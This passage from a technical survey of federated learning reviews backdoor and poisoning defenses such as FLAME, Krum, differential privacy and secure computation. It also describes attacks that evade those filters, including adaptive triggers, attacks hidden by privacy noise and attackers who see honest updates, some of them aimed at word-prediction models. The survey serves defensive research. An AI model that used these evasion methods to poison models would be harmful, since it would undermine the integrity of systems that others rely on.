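Their method hides each number in a polynomial. For example, a client could hide 7 in the line $f(x) = 7 + 3x$, where 3 is random, and send the values 10, 13 and 16 to three other clients. One value reveals nothing about the 7, but any two determine the line. Using more random terms protects against larger groups of colluding clients. The clients calculate with these values and send the server shares of the distances between updates. The server can recover the distances from these shares even if some clients send false shares.

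This only works if the number of clients $n$ satisfies

$$n > \max\{3k,\; 2(z+k)\}$$

where $k$ clients are malicious and $z$ collude to learn about others' data. Out of 100 clients, at most 33 can be malicious, compared with 49 under FLAME. If 20 are malicious, the guarantee holds against groups of up to 29 colluding clients.

Communication per client grows with the number of weights times $n^2$. For 100 clients and 2.7 million weights, that product is 27 billion, far too much for a phone. Egger and Bitar therefore suggest that each client estimate how the error changes in a few random directions and share only those estimates instead of a number for every weight. In their tests on fine-tuning language models, this greatly reduced communication. Their label-flipping results measure accuracy, so they don't show how well the method stops backdoors.

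### How the designs compare

A design that computes quickly and privately may not have good evidence that it stops backdoors. The table lists what each design leaves visible, which attackers it covers and what its tests measured. Overheads are for one round unless stated otherwise, and they come from different machines and models.

| Design | What remains visible | Attackers covered | Whom clients must trust | Measured cost | What the attack tests measured |
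|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, private FLAME | Accepted clients to both servers, the sum to one | Fewer than half of clients, curious servers | Two servers not to collude | Under 13 minutes for 50 clients and 2.7 million weights | Backdoor success and accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accepted clients and clipping factors to the servers | Fewer than half of clients, curious servers | Two servers not to collude | 151 seconds for 64 clients and 2.8 million weights | Backdoor success and accuracy |
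| Rieger and colleagues | No individual models outside enclaves | Fewer than half of clients, curious server and clients | Makers of the processors | 29.5 seconds for a client to check 20 models | Detection of backdoored models |
| Wu and colleagues | No individual updates outside enclaves | A minority of server owners | Makers of the processors and most server owners | Nearly twice the training time with one enclave | Accuracy when the server excludes clients |
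| Kasyap and colleagues | Disguised comparisons to the servers, and probably the weights to anyone | Malicious clients and all but one server | One server | 13 gigabytes for Krum with 100 clients and 100,000 weights | Accuracy |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | All updates to the server | Up to half of clients, a cheating server | The server, to keep updates private | Minutes to make and check proofs | Accuracy |
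| Egger and Bitar | Distances between updates to the server | Fewer than a third of clients, curious server | All clients not to collude with the server | Communication per client proportional to weights times clients squared | Accuracy |

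## Can differential privacy give both privacy and protection from backdoors?

Secure computation can hide clients' updates from the servers, but it does not limit how far a malicious client can change the model or how much the finished model reveals about its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can affect the result, so it could in principle help with both problems. Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri have used differential privacy in federated learning, according to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022).

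### What the guarantee means

Suppose two datasets $d$ and $d'$ are identical except for one contribution. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in E] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\epsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can become because of that contribution, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. An outcome can become about 1.1 times as likely at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 times at $\epsilon = 1$, and about 3,000 times at $\epsilon = 8$. A small $\epsilon$ means strong privacy, because someone who studies the model can hardly tell whether the contribution was included.

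The usual method is to clip each contribution and then add Gaussian noise. Clipping fixes the sensitivity $\Delta$, which is the most that one contribution can change the result. For a single release and $\epsilon$ below 1, noise with the following standard deviation is enough:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Halving $\epsilon$ therefore doubles the noise. Every training round uses the clients' data again, so the budget also adds up across rounds. In the simplest accounting, 300 rounds at $\epsilon = 0.01$ total $\epsilon = 3$, though more careful methods give lower totals.

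### Whose contribution, and who adds the noise

A contribution can be one record or everything a client holds. Record-level privacy hides whether a particular record, such as a photo, was in a client's data. Client-level privacy hides whether the client took part, which is a stronger guarantee because a client may have thousands of records.

Who adds the noise also matters. Clients can clip the gradient of each example during training and add noise to the sum, so their updates are already noisy when they reach the server. Alternatively, the server can clip whole updates and add noise when it combines them. This usually reduces accuracy less, but clients have to trust the server because it sees their updates before adding the noise. In most experiments, noise from clients protects records and noise from the server protects clients, although other combinations are possible.

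Neither arrangement protects against both a curious server and malicious clients. Noise added by the server doesn't protect against a curious server. Noise added by the clients does, but malicious clients control their own software and can skip adding it.

Adding noise to a securely computed sum comes closer to solving the problem because, unlike a filter, it does not require anyone to compare clients. The system must still force clients to clip their updates, for example with the zero-knowledge proofs in RoFL and EIFFeL.

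### Why privacy should limit poison

Suppose that without an attacker, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that gives the attacker's answer on a certain trigger input. Under client-level privacy with $\epsilon = 1$, one malicious client can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, plus $\delta$. This bound holds for anything the client sends, any trigger and any distribution of the honest clients' data. A defense against a generic adversary needs this kind of guarantee, which filters such as Krum and the one in FLAME cannot provide.

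The limit weakens quickly when there are several attackers. If two datasets differ in $k$ contributions, the guarantee becomes

$$\Pr[M(d) \in E] \le e^{k\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in E] + \frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

In the same example, three malicious clients could raise the chance from 1% to 20%, and four could raise it to 55%. For five, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance. Limiting 20 malicious clients to the increase allowed for one would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and about 20 times as much noise.

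The same formula applies to poisoned records under record-level privacy. A malicious client with 100 poisoned records counts as a group of 100, even if it adds its noise honestly.

### Certified robustness

Xie and colleagues used this reasoning to certify models against poisoning. One of their two certificates, certified prediction, guarantees that the model's answer on a given input stays the same no matter what a limited number of malicious clients do.

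Let $p_A$ be the model's average confidence in its first choice over many training runs, and $p_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. With $k$ malicious clients, $p_A$ can fall by a factor of at most $e^{k\epsilon}$, and $p_B$ can rise by the same factor. Ignoring $\delta$, the first choice therefore stays ahead as long as

$$k < \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

With confidences of 90% and 5% and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 2.9, so the answer is safe from up to two malicious clients. Halving $\epsilon$ would make it safe from up to five if the confidences stayed the same. But halving $\epsilon$ takes stronger noise, which usually makes the model less confident. If the confidences became 50% and 40%, the right-hand side would be 0.4, and the certificate would not cover even one malicious client.

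Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on digits, small images and tweets. Moderately strong privacy improved certified prediction, but very strong privacy made it worse, probably because the model lost too much accuracy. When clients' data differed more, models were less accurate and so tolerated fewer malicious clients. The certificate is valid for any data distribution, but the number of attackers it covers depends on the distribution.

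The other certificate, certified attack inefficacy, sets a lower limit on how badly the attack does by the attacker's own measure. It always improves with more privacy, so it is a poor guide by itself. A model that learned almost nothing from its training data would score well on it.

A record-level certificate covers a limited number of poisoned records, such as examples an attacker planted in honest clients' data. It holds only if every client follows the private training procedure, so it does not cover clients that tamper with their own training.

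### How much noise a fixed share of attackers requires

The server needs less noise to hide a single client's update as a federation grows. If it clips updates to length $S$ and averages $m$ of them, one client can move the average by only about $S/m$.

The saving disappears if the attackers are a fixed share of the clients. A malicious share $\alpha$ can move the average by $\alpha S$, whether there are 100 clients or 100,000. With $\delta = 0.00001$, limiting the whole group to $\epsilon = 1$ in one round takes noise on every weight of about

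$$\sigma \approx 4.8\,\alpha S$$

For a malicious share of 1%, this is 48 times the noise that FLAME adds to its image classifier, and for 20% it is nearly 1,000 times. Because noise is added to each of the classifier's 2.7 million weights, even the smaller amount would have a total length about 80 times that of the longest permitted update. The model is unlikely to remain useful with that much noise.

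This calculation applies to only one standard method, and other methods might do better. But it suggests that clipping and noise alone cannot give a federation with many attackers both a strong formal guarantee and good accuracy.

### An early measurement

In experiments, noise has worked much better against backdoors than one would expect from the formal guarantees. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro published an early comparison in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022). In their main test on handwritten digits, 2,400 clients trained a classifier, and the server selected 24 in each round, one of them malicious. The attacker turned one corner pixel white in training images and labeled those images as 0. The table gives the results after 300 rounds, in percent.

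| Defense | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 |
| Clipping to length 5 | 37 | About 90 |
| Clipping to length 3 | 7 | About 90 |
| Clipping to length 5 with a little noise | 16 | About 90 |
| Client noise, $\epsilon = 7.5$ | 47 | 82 |
| Client noise, $\epsilon = 3$ | 10 | 62 or 69 |
| Server noise, $\epsilon = 8$ | 38 | 83 |
| Server noise, $\epsilon = 3$ | 6 | 78 |

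Both kinds of private training stopped most of the attack at $\epsilon = 3$. Naseri and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as limited, but with client noise it was more than 20 points. (They give both 62% and 69% for this setting.)

They also conclude that private training stops backdoors better than clipping alone, which is true with the looser clipping bound. With the tighter one, clipping alone reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy near 90%, so adding noise could reduce the attack's success only a little further on this task.

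The formal guarantee does not explain these results. At $\epsilon = 3$, it still allows one attacker to make an outcome up to about 20 times as likely. In another test, ten of 100 clients were malicious, and server noise at $\epsilon = 3$ reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 20%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. For a group of ten, the guarantee allows a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, so the protection must have come from the effect of clipping and noise on this particular attack.

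However, when honest clients added noise and the attackers did not, the attack worked better than with no defense at all, probably because the noise and clipping weakened only the honest clients' training. Honest clients who protect their privacy in this way can therefore make the model easier to backdoor.

Naseri and colleagues also tested inference attacks. In a federation of four clients, a server that only observed the updates could tell whether an image had been in a client's training data 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Client noise at $\epsilon = 8.6$ reduced this to 58%, but main-task accuracy fell from 82% to 68%. On shopping records, the same noise reduced the server's success from 71% to 51% and main-task accuracy from 84% to 65%.

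Property inference was harder to prevent. The clients trained a model to recognize gender in photos of faces, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in one client's photos. Record-level privacy did not help, because hiding any one photo does not hide a pattern across all of them. Client-level privacy, which should help in theory, lowered the attacker's score only from 87% to 85% at $\epsilon = 8.1$. At $\epsilon = 4.7$, the gender classifier was right only 57% of the time.

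These experiments are good evidence that differential privacy can help with each problem, but weaker evidence that it can solve both at once. Naseri and colleagues tested backdoor and inference attacks on different datasets and in federations of different sizes, so they did not show that a single model, trained at one noise level, resisted both.

### FLAME's "backdoor-free" theorem

FLAME clips updates and adds noise at the server, as client-level differential privacy does. Nguyen and colleagues use this resemblance to justify the amount of noise. Their theorem states that a differentially private model is "backdoor-free" if the aggregator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times the clipping bound, where

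$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

This is the standard noise formula with the sensitivity set to roughly the clipping bound. The proof covers only linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

The larger problem is the size of $\epsilon$. With the noise factor of 0.001 for images and text and $\delta = 0.00001$, a common choice, the formula gives

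$$\epsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln 125{,}000}}{0.001} \approx \frac{4.845}{0.001} = 4{,}845$$

The factor $e^{4845}$ has 2,105 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a guarantee this loose rules out practically nothing. The value is also only nominal, because the formula is not valid for $\epsilon$ above 1.

Nguyen and colleagues report similar values of 3,705 for images, 4,191 for text and 395 for IoT traffic. These imply a $\delta$ between about 0.0002 and 0.0013.

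Comparing the noise with one client's effect on the average leads to the same conclusion. Even when the filter accepts 51 clients, one clipped update can move the average by about 20 times the noise in any one direction, so an observer who knew the other updates could easily tell whether that client took part. A client can also affect which other clients the filter accepts, which may change the average further.

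Every positive amount of noise corresponds to some $\epsilon$, so calling a model differentially private means little unless $\epsilon$ is small. Even a small $\epsilon$ for one client would not be enough in FLAME's main image tests, where 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. By the group formula, those 20 clients have a nominal $\epsilon$ of nearly 97,000 in a single round.

In the FLGUARD paper, Nguyen and colleagues had distinguished their noise from privacy noise. They wrote that differential privacy protects clients' data from a curious aggregator and assumes that clients train truthfully, while their clipping and noise are meant for clients who may not train truthfully. That seems the better description. FLAME's noise may well help against backdoors, but the evidence comes from experiments, in which filtering and clipping greatly reduced the noise needed.

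Noise this weak probably does little for privacy either. Naseri and colleagues tested noise equal to 0.0004 times the clipping bound against a malicious client that tried to infer whether certain images were in the other clients' training data. The client's success rate fell only from 75% to 71%.

### When privacy noise hides the attackers

A designer might combine the two approaches, with clients adding noise for privacy and the server filtering out malicious updates. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this combination in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (June 2026) and found that the noise can also hide the attackers.

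The experiments used 120 clients, with 30 taking part in each round, six of them malicious. The task was to recognize handwritten digits. Each malicious client poisoned half of its data, using a white square near the top right corner of the image as the trigger. Honest clients trained with record-level privacy. The malicious clients left out the privacy noise in one version of the attack and added it, as the protocol required, in the other.

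Li and colleagues ran six defenses: Krum, FLAME, FreqFed, DeepSight (which compares how the submitted models behave), MESAS (which combines six statistical measures) and FLShield (in which clients vote on one another's models). For each defense, they recorded the share of malicious updates and the share of honest updates it kept. The table shows the results, in percent, at $\epsilon = 1$ when half of each client's images came from one dominant digit.

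| Defense | Malicious kept, without noise | Honest kept, without noise | Attack success, without noise | Malicious kept, with noise | Honest kept, with noise | Attack success, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.7 | – | – | 77.3 |
| DeepSight | 4 | 100 | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 |
| FLAME | 2 | 66 | 12.8 | 41 | 56 | 65.2 |
| MESAS | 73 | 97 | 96.0 | 90 | 79 | 71.2 |
| Krum | 98 | 42 | 100.0 | 41 | 56 | 41.9 |
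| FreqFed | 97 | 42 | 100.0 | 42 | 56 | 60.7 |
| FLShield | 37 | 37 | 48.1 | 38 | 37 | 90.6 |

"Without noise" and "with noise" refer to the malicious clients only, as the honest clients added noise in both cases.

DeepSight and FLAME show the masking effect most clearly. Both removed nearly all the malicious updates that had no noise. When the malicious clients added noise, DeepSight kept every update, and FLAME kept about 16 of the 30, the smallest majority it can accept. FLAME's selection was not much better than picking 16 at random.

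Without a defense, noise weakens the backdoor, so an attacker has a reason to skip the noise that the privacy protocol requires. Against the FLAME defense, however, following the protocol raised the attack success rate from 12.8% to 65.2%.

The other four defenses are weaker evidence of masking because they had trouble even when the malicious clients added no noise. In that case, Krum and FreqFed kept nearly all the malicious updates and fewer than half of the honest ones. Both did better when the malicious clients added noise. FLShield could not distinguish malicious updates from honest ones in either case, and its attack success rates mean little because the model's accuracy had fallen to about 11%, close to random guessing among ten digits.

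Adding the FLAME filter also lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 55% at $\epsilon = 1$, with noise on every client's update.

### Why noise hides a direction

Noise hides the attackers because it can be much longer than the update itself. In a large network, the noise from two clients points in almost unrelated directions. If the noise is $r$ times as long as each update, two updates with cosine similarity $c$ end up with a similarity of about

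$$\frac{c}{1 + r^2}$$

If $r$ is 30, two identical malicious updates have a similarity of 0.0011 after noise is added, and two honest updates that originally had a similarity of 0.5 have 0.0006. In a network with 400,000 weights, chance alone typically changes the similarity by about 0.0016, more than the difference between these two values. Li and colleagues measured the same effect. Pairs of attackers were clearly more alike than other pairs before noise was added, but afterwards the similarities of all pairs clustered near zero.

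The formula also explains why weaker privacy reduces masking. Raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 5 reduced the noise in these experiments to about a quarter, which makes the remaining similarity up to 18 times as large. FLAME then kept 37% of the noisy malicious updates and 59% of the honest ones. At $\epsilon = 10$, it kept 10% of the malicious updates and 76% of the honest ones, and the attack success rate fell to 13.2%. A defender can therefore recover some ability to detect attackers by giving honest clients less privacy.

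The amount of noise needed to hide an attacker also depends on the clients' data. At $\epsilon = 5$, FLAME kept only 2% of the noisy malicious updates when each client had a random mix of digits, compared with 37% when each had a dominant digit. In a test on tweets, FLAME kept 1% of such updates even at $\epsilon = 1$. Masking is a real danger, but the privacy budget alone does not determine whether it occurs, and an aggregator that cannot see the clients' data has little way to predict it.

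Li and colleagues also built an attack that exploits masking. They found that server noise strong enough to halve the attack's success rate reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to little better than guessing.

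## How well do the defenses and the threat model stand up to independent tests?

The FLAME paper reported attack success rates at or near 0% in most of its experiments. Other researchers have measured rates from 2% to nearly 100% against the same defense. Some of them used stronger attacks, but much of the variation seems to come from differences in how each group selected clients, wrote its code and set up training.

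### Rerunning attacks and defenses under common rules

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) implements 14 attacks and 17 defenses in one software framework so that they can be compared fairly. In the main test on CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and the server chose 10 clients at random in each round. Each malicious client poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack began after the model had been trained and lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over the last 30 of those rounds. The A3FL and IBA attacks adjust the trigger to suit the model.

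| Defense | Fixed trigger | Split trigger (DBA) | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

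FLAME did worse than plain averaging against every attack except IBA, which always succeeded. Dao and colleagues' description of this as "partial mitigation" is too generous. Against the fixed trigger, FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious clients, and 4.1% of the clients it rejected were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have worked better, since about 15% were malicious in an average round with at least one attacker. The figures imply that FLAME rejected about four of the ten clients in such a round, nearly all of them honest, which raised the malicious share from 15% of all clients to about 23% of those it kept.

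Krum did best overall, but an attacker who enlarged the malicious updates and sent them in a single round succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. Clipping stopped that attack completely. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum an unfair advantage by supplying the number of malicious clients in each round. It caught 84.5% of A3FL's malicious updates, but the attack still succeeded 60.5% of the time. Even a good detector misses a few updates, and over hundreds of rounds these can be enough to implant the backdoor.

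IBA's perfect score is partly misleading because its trigger made the model misclassify inputs up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. A defense that only examines updates cannot prevent those errors.

FLAME also rejected many honest clients when nobody was attacking. On handwritten characters, its filter rejected 39.3% of honest clients, though accuracy was only slightly lower than under plain averaging (72.6% versus 74.8%).

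### Client selection and code errors

In the original DBA experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, on a fixed schedule. Dao and colleagues found that when participants were selected at random, DBA's split trigger was much less effective than a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. When they restored the original schedule, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

Selection is probably not the whole explanation. In *Hammer and Anvil*, all 20 clients took part in every round, yet DBA succeeded only 1.4% of the time even with no defense.

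Some published attacks also looked stronger than they were because of mistakes in the code. A3FL's code allowed poisoned images to have values that no real image could have. According to Dao and colleagues, correcting this weakened the attack considerably, although it still succeeded 96.9% of the time against plain averaging in their benchmark. Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. 3DFed's code miscalculated a distance that DeepSight uses, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates.

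### The withdrawn claim about FLAME

One reported failure of FLAME was also a mistake. In *More is Better (Mostly)*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors in graph neural networks, which learn from data with connected points, such as molecules. In the version published at a security conference, they reported that their attack worked despite FLAME.

Nguyen and colleagues say the experiment had left out clipping and noise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in their implementation in a footnote to the corrected paper and call the original statement incorrect, but they don't say what the mistake was.

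The corrected paper tests only FoolsGold, which did not stop the attack, and has no new test of FLAME. We therefore no longer have evidence that FLAME fails against this attack, and we have none that it succeeds. The attack was also fairly weak in the setting most like FLAME's own tests. With 100 clients, 5% to 20% of them malicious, the split trigger worked between 1% and 20% of the time.

Leaving out clipping and noise can completely change a result, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' own model alignment test.

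### Why tests of FLAME disagree

Three independent groups tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with simple patch triggers and got very different results. The basic attack in *Infighting in the Dark* had an average success rate of 1.8%, Lian and colleagues measured 27.7% for a full trigger, and Dao and colleagues measured 84.2%.

The first and last of these studies both drew ten of 100 clients per round, but *Infighting in the Dark* had three malicious clients, while the benchmark by Dao and colleagues had ten. Two or more attackers were therefore in the same round about 26% of the time in the benchmark, compared with 2.6% in *Infighting in the Dark*. The benchmark's attack also lasted three times as long, and both differences favor the attacker in the benchmark.

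The two groups may also have run different versions of FLAME. Dao and colleagues classify it as an anomaly detection method and describe only its filter. Their description of another defense, BackdoorIndicator, includes a sentence about reducing noise through clustering and clipping, which fits FLAME. This leaves some doubt about whether they tested all three steps. If they ran only the filter, their result has the same flaw as the withdrawn claim.

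*G²uardFL* (2023), which introduces a competing defense, reports even worse results for FLAME on some data. With FLAME in use, attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, 87.2% on handwritten digits and 99.5% on Reddit text, where Nguyen and colleagues had reported 0%. In both papers, the word predictor was right about 22.7% of the time without an attack, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defense. The models were therefore probably similar, and the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the attacks or in the implementation of FLAME than from the models.

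Researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's defense carefully than their own, so Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Krum and FoolsGold also call for caution.

These results don't show how well private FLAME works. Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that sees every update. The private version uses a different clustering algorithm, and noise added to the updates for privacy can hide attackers from the filter.

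### An attacker who sees the honest updates

The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* sees every honest update before sending its own. The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which one, two, four or eight were malicious.

The attack exposes a weakness in Krum's assumption that an update close to the honest ones is safe. With one malicious client, Krum selected the malicious update in every round, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time. One malicious client also defeated clipping updates to a fixed length, and the backdoor worked 90% of the time. Two malicious clients were enough to defeat median-of-means, which averages clients' updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages.

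In the paper's proposed defense, Krum+, the server first trains the model with Krum, then trains it further on a small set of clean data, limiting the size of each adjustment. To get past Krum, an attacker has to keep its update close to the honest ones, which should leave a weaker backdoor that the further training can erase.

With 2,000 clean images, Krum+ reduced the attack success rate to between 5% and 36%, depending on the trigger and the number of attackers. The study counts an attack as failed if its success rate is below 50%. This standard is much looser than FLAME's goal of eliminating the backdoor, and a trigger that works 36% of the time could still be very useful to an attacker.

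Krum+ also lowers accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. The reported loss of at most about four points includes only the drop from the extra training. Krum itself had already lowered accuracy, so final accuracy was 70% to 76%, compared with 82% to 85% for attacked models with no defense. With only 500 clean images, it was 57% to 64%.

The paper's abstract states that, with the right parameters, the combination "must succeed against any attack". The paper argues that Krum stops every backdoor above a certain strength and further training removes every backdoor below another. The combination stops every backdoor only if these ranges overlap, which the paper tests but does not prove. The paper also tests Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive further training, but only against further training without Krum, where the attack's success rate fell from 95.5% to 35.7%.

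Krum+ does not meet FLAME's definition of a generic defense, because it requires the server to have clean data that resemble the clients' data. Having such data can also reduce the benefit of federated learning. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's clean examples was 94.7% accurate, about three percentage points below the models trained with Krum+.

Krum+ is also hard to make private, because Krum's result reveals one client's update even if the servers hide the calculation. But a private protocol would make this attacker less realistic, because malicious clients could then see the honest updates only by colluding with the servers.

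*Hammer and Anvil* did not test FLAME, but it cites an evaluation from the paper that introduced MESAS, in which nine malicious clients out of 20 defeated FLAME. Nine is within FLAME's limit of fewer than half, but FLAME's filter must keep at least 11 of the 20 clients, and only 11 are honest. If the filter excludes even one honest client, it must accept a malicious one to reach 11.

### An earlier warning

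In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) had already found that an attack called F3BA could get past most of the seven defenses they tested. Their main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with random selection. F3BA undermines the assumption that a backdoored update must be unusually large or differ from honest updates in many weights.

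The seven defenses included DeepSight, whose four designers all worked on FLAME too, but not FLAME itself. DeepSight did not stop the attack. Fang and Chen explain that its clustering became unstable because the clients' data differed so much, and that DeepSight then worked no better than plain averaging.

They call these data extremely non-iid, but Dao and colleagues used the same method to divide images among clients and made the clients' data differ more. Even in that benchmark, DeepSight's results varied greatly between datasets. It caught only 10.4% of malicious updates with a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 but 93.7% on handwritten characters, where each client had one person's writing. A defender who knows only that the data are "non-iid" therefore has little basis for predicting whether DeepSight will work.

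Fang and Chen also varied the number of attackers against Bulyan, a rule that selects updates and then checks each weight for agreement among a majority of them. Bulyan requires at least $4k+3$ clients to withstand $k$ malicious ones, so with 20 clients it can withstand at most four. The table shows the results after 100 rounds, in percent.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
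|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 66.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 92.5 | 63.3 | 25.7 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 22.7 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 56.8 | 19.0 |

With four attackers, there were still enough clients to meet Bulyan's requirement, but the backdoor usually worked. Bulyan is meant to keep malicious clients from disrupting training, but a model can train successfully and still acquire a backdoor.

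A certified defense called CRFL, which clips the model's weights and adds noise, could stop the attack in most rounds, but the noise this required cut the model's accuracy by nearly half. Fang and Chen recommend Bulyan or CRFL only where accuracy is already high enough or matters less.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

These tests all give the attacker at least 3% of the clients, and some give it more than 40%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Virat Shejwalkar and three colleagues, two of them at Google, argue that such shares are unrealistic in large deployments. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25% of its clients.

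Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically use at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, pay for access to devices that someone else has compromised, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid Android's security checks and keep up with changes to the training software.

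At $25 per phone, an attacker would spend $2.5 million to control 0.01% of a billion clients, not counting engineers' pay, and $6.25 billion to control 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker with that many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably control the server too, which the usual threat model excludes.

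Their experiments also suggest that simple defenses are enough against such small shares. With plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. With robust rules, including simple clipping, even 1% of clients usually reduced accuracy by less than one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that deployed applications, including Gboard, Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank's credit-risk models, still used only plain averaging.

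However, these experiments cover only untargeted attacks, not backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, a backdoor needed only 0.01% of clients with model poisoning but 0.5% with data poisoning, five times the supposed limit. The argument about small shares is therefore more reassuring for data poisoning than for model poisoning. But the 0.01% result came from an undefended system, and clipping would probably have made the attack harder.

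### Fake clients and small federations

*MPAF* (2022) agrees that attackers can usually compromise only a tiny share of real clients, but argues that they can register fake ones instead. Fake clients don't need real training data, because the server sends them the global model.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that a fake client costs an attacker $1. In a federation with 3,400 honest clients that used clipping, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points when 20% of all clients were fake (850 clients, costing $850). It fell by 17 points when 30% were fake (1,458 clients, costing $1,458).

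The price of a given share rises with the size of the federation. At the same rate, controlling 20% of the clients of a keyboard with a billion honest users would take 250 million fake clients and cost $250 million, even if nobody noticed them. A 0.01% share would cost about $100,000, far less than buying phones. Fake clients therefore make small attacks on large systems cheaper, but they make large malicious shares plausible mainly in federations with hundreds or thousands of clients.

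Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake accounts out. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its security checks before it uses federated learning. This is reasonable advice for Google, but a smaller company may have weaker checks. Both studies of fake clients measured damage to accuracy, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

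If 20 hospitals train a model together, a single malicious hospital makes up 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such federations of institutions, and they found that untargeted data poisoning had no effect there even with plain averaging. But in *Hammer and Anvil*, an attacker who controlled only one of 20 clients defeated Krum.

### When a round happens to include many attackers

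In Dao and colleagues' main test, the chance that exactly $j$ of the ten clients in a round were malicious is

$$\Pr[X=j] = \frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{90}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

This gives each round a 33% chance of having no attackers, 41% of one, 20% of two and 6% of three or more. Attackers make up at least half of the clients in only about one round in 1,500. Over the benchmark's 300 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 18%. FLAME's assumption of an honest majority therefore probably held throughout most runs, so losing the majority does not explain its poor results on the benchmark.

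If 100 of a million phones are malicious (0.01%) and each round selects 1,000 phones at random, about one round in ten includes a malicious phone. Fewer than one round in ten million includes five or more, and even five would be only 0.5% of the round. Random selection is therefore likely to give attackers a majority only if rounds are small and attackers already make up a sizable share of the population.

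Over 5,000 rounds, however, at least one of those 100 phones would take part in about 475. For a large phone deployment, testing against a patient attacker with very few clients is more realistic than testing against one who controls 40% of the clients in a round.

### Theoretical limits on finding backdoors

A defender also cannot expect a method that rules out every backdoor. According to Fang and Chen's summary, *Attack of the Tails* (Hongyi Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make even a clean model give a wrong answer.

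A model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors, so a complete defense against backdoors would also have to solve adversarial examples. Solving adversarial examples, however, would not necessarily prevent backdoors. This relationship also does not determine how many clients an attacker needs or whether a given defense will stop a given attack.

Searching a finished model for a backdoor can be hard too, even for a defender who has a clean model $g$ to compare it with. Suppose each input is a list of yes-or-no values. Take a logical formula made up of $m$ conditions, and let $c_j(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ meets condition $j$ and 0 otherwise. A small neural network can compute

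$$h(x) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j(x) - (m-1)\right)$$

This equals 1 if the input meets every condition and 0 otherwise, so the model $f = g + h$ differs from the clean model on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

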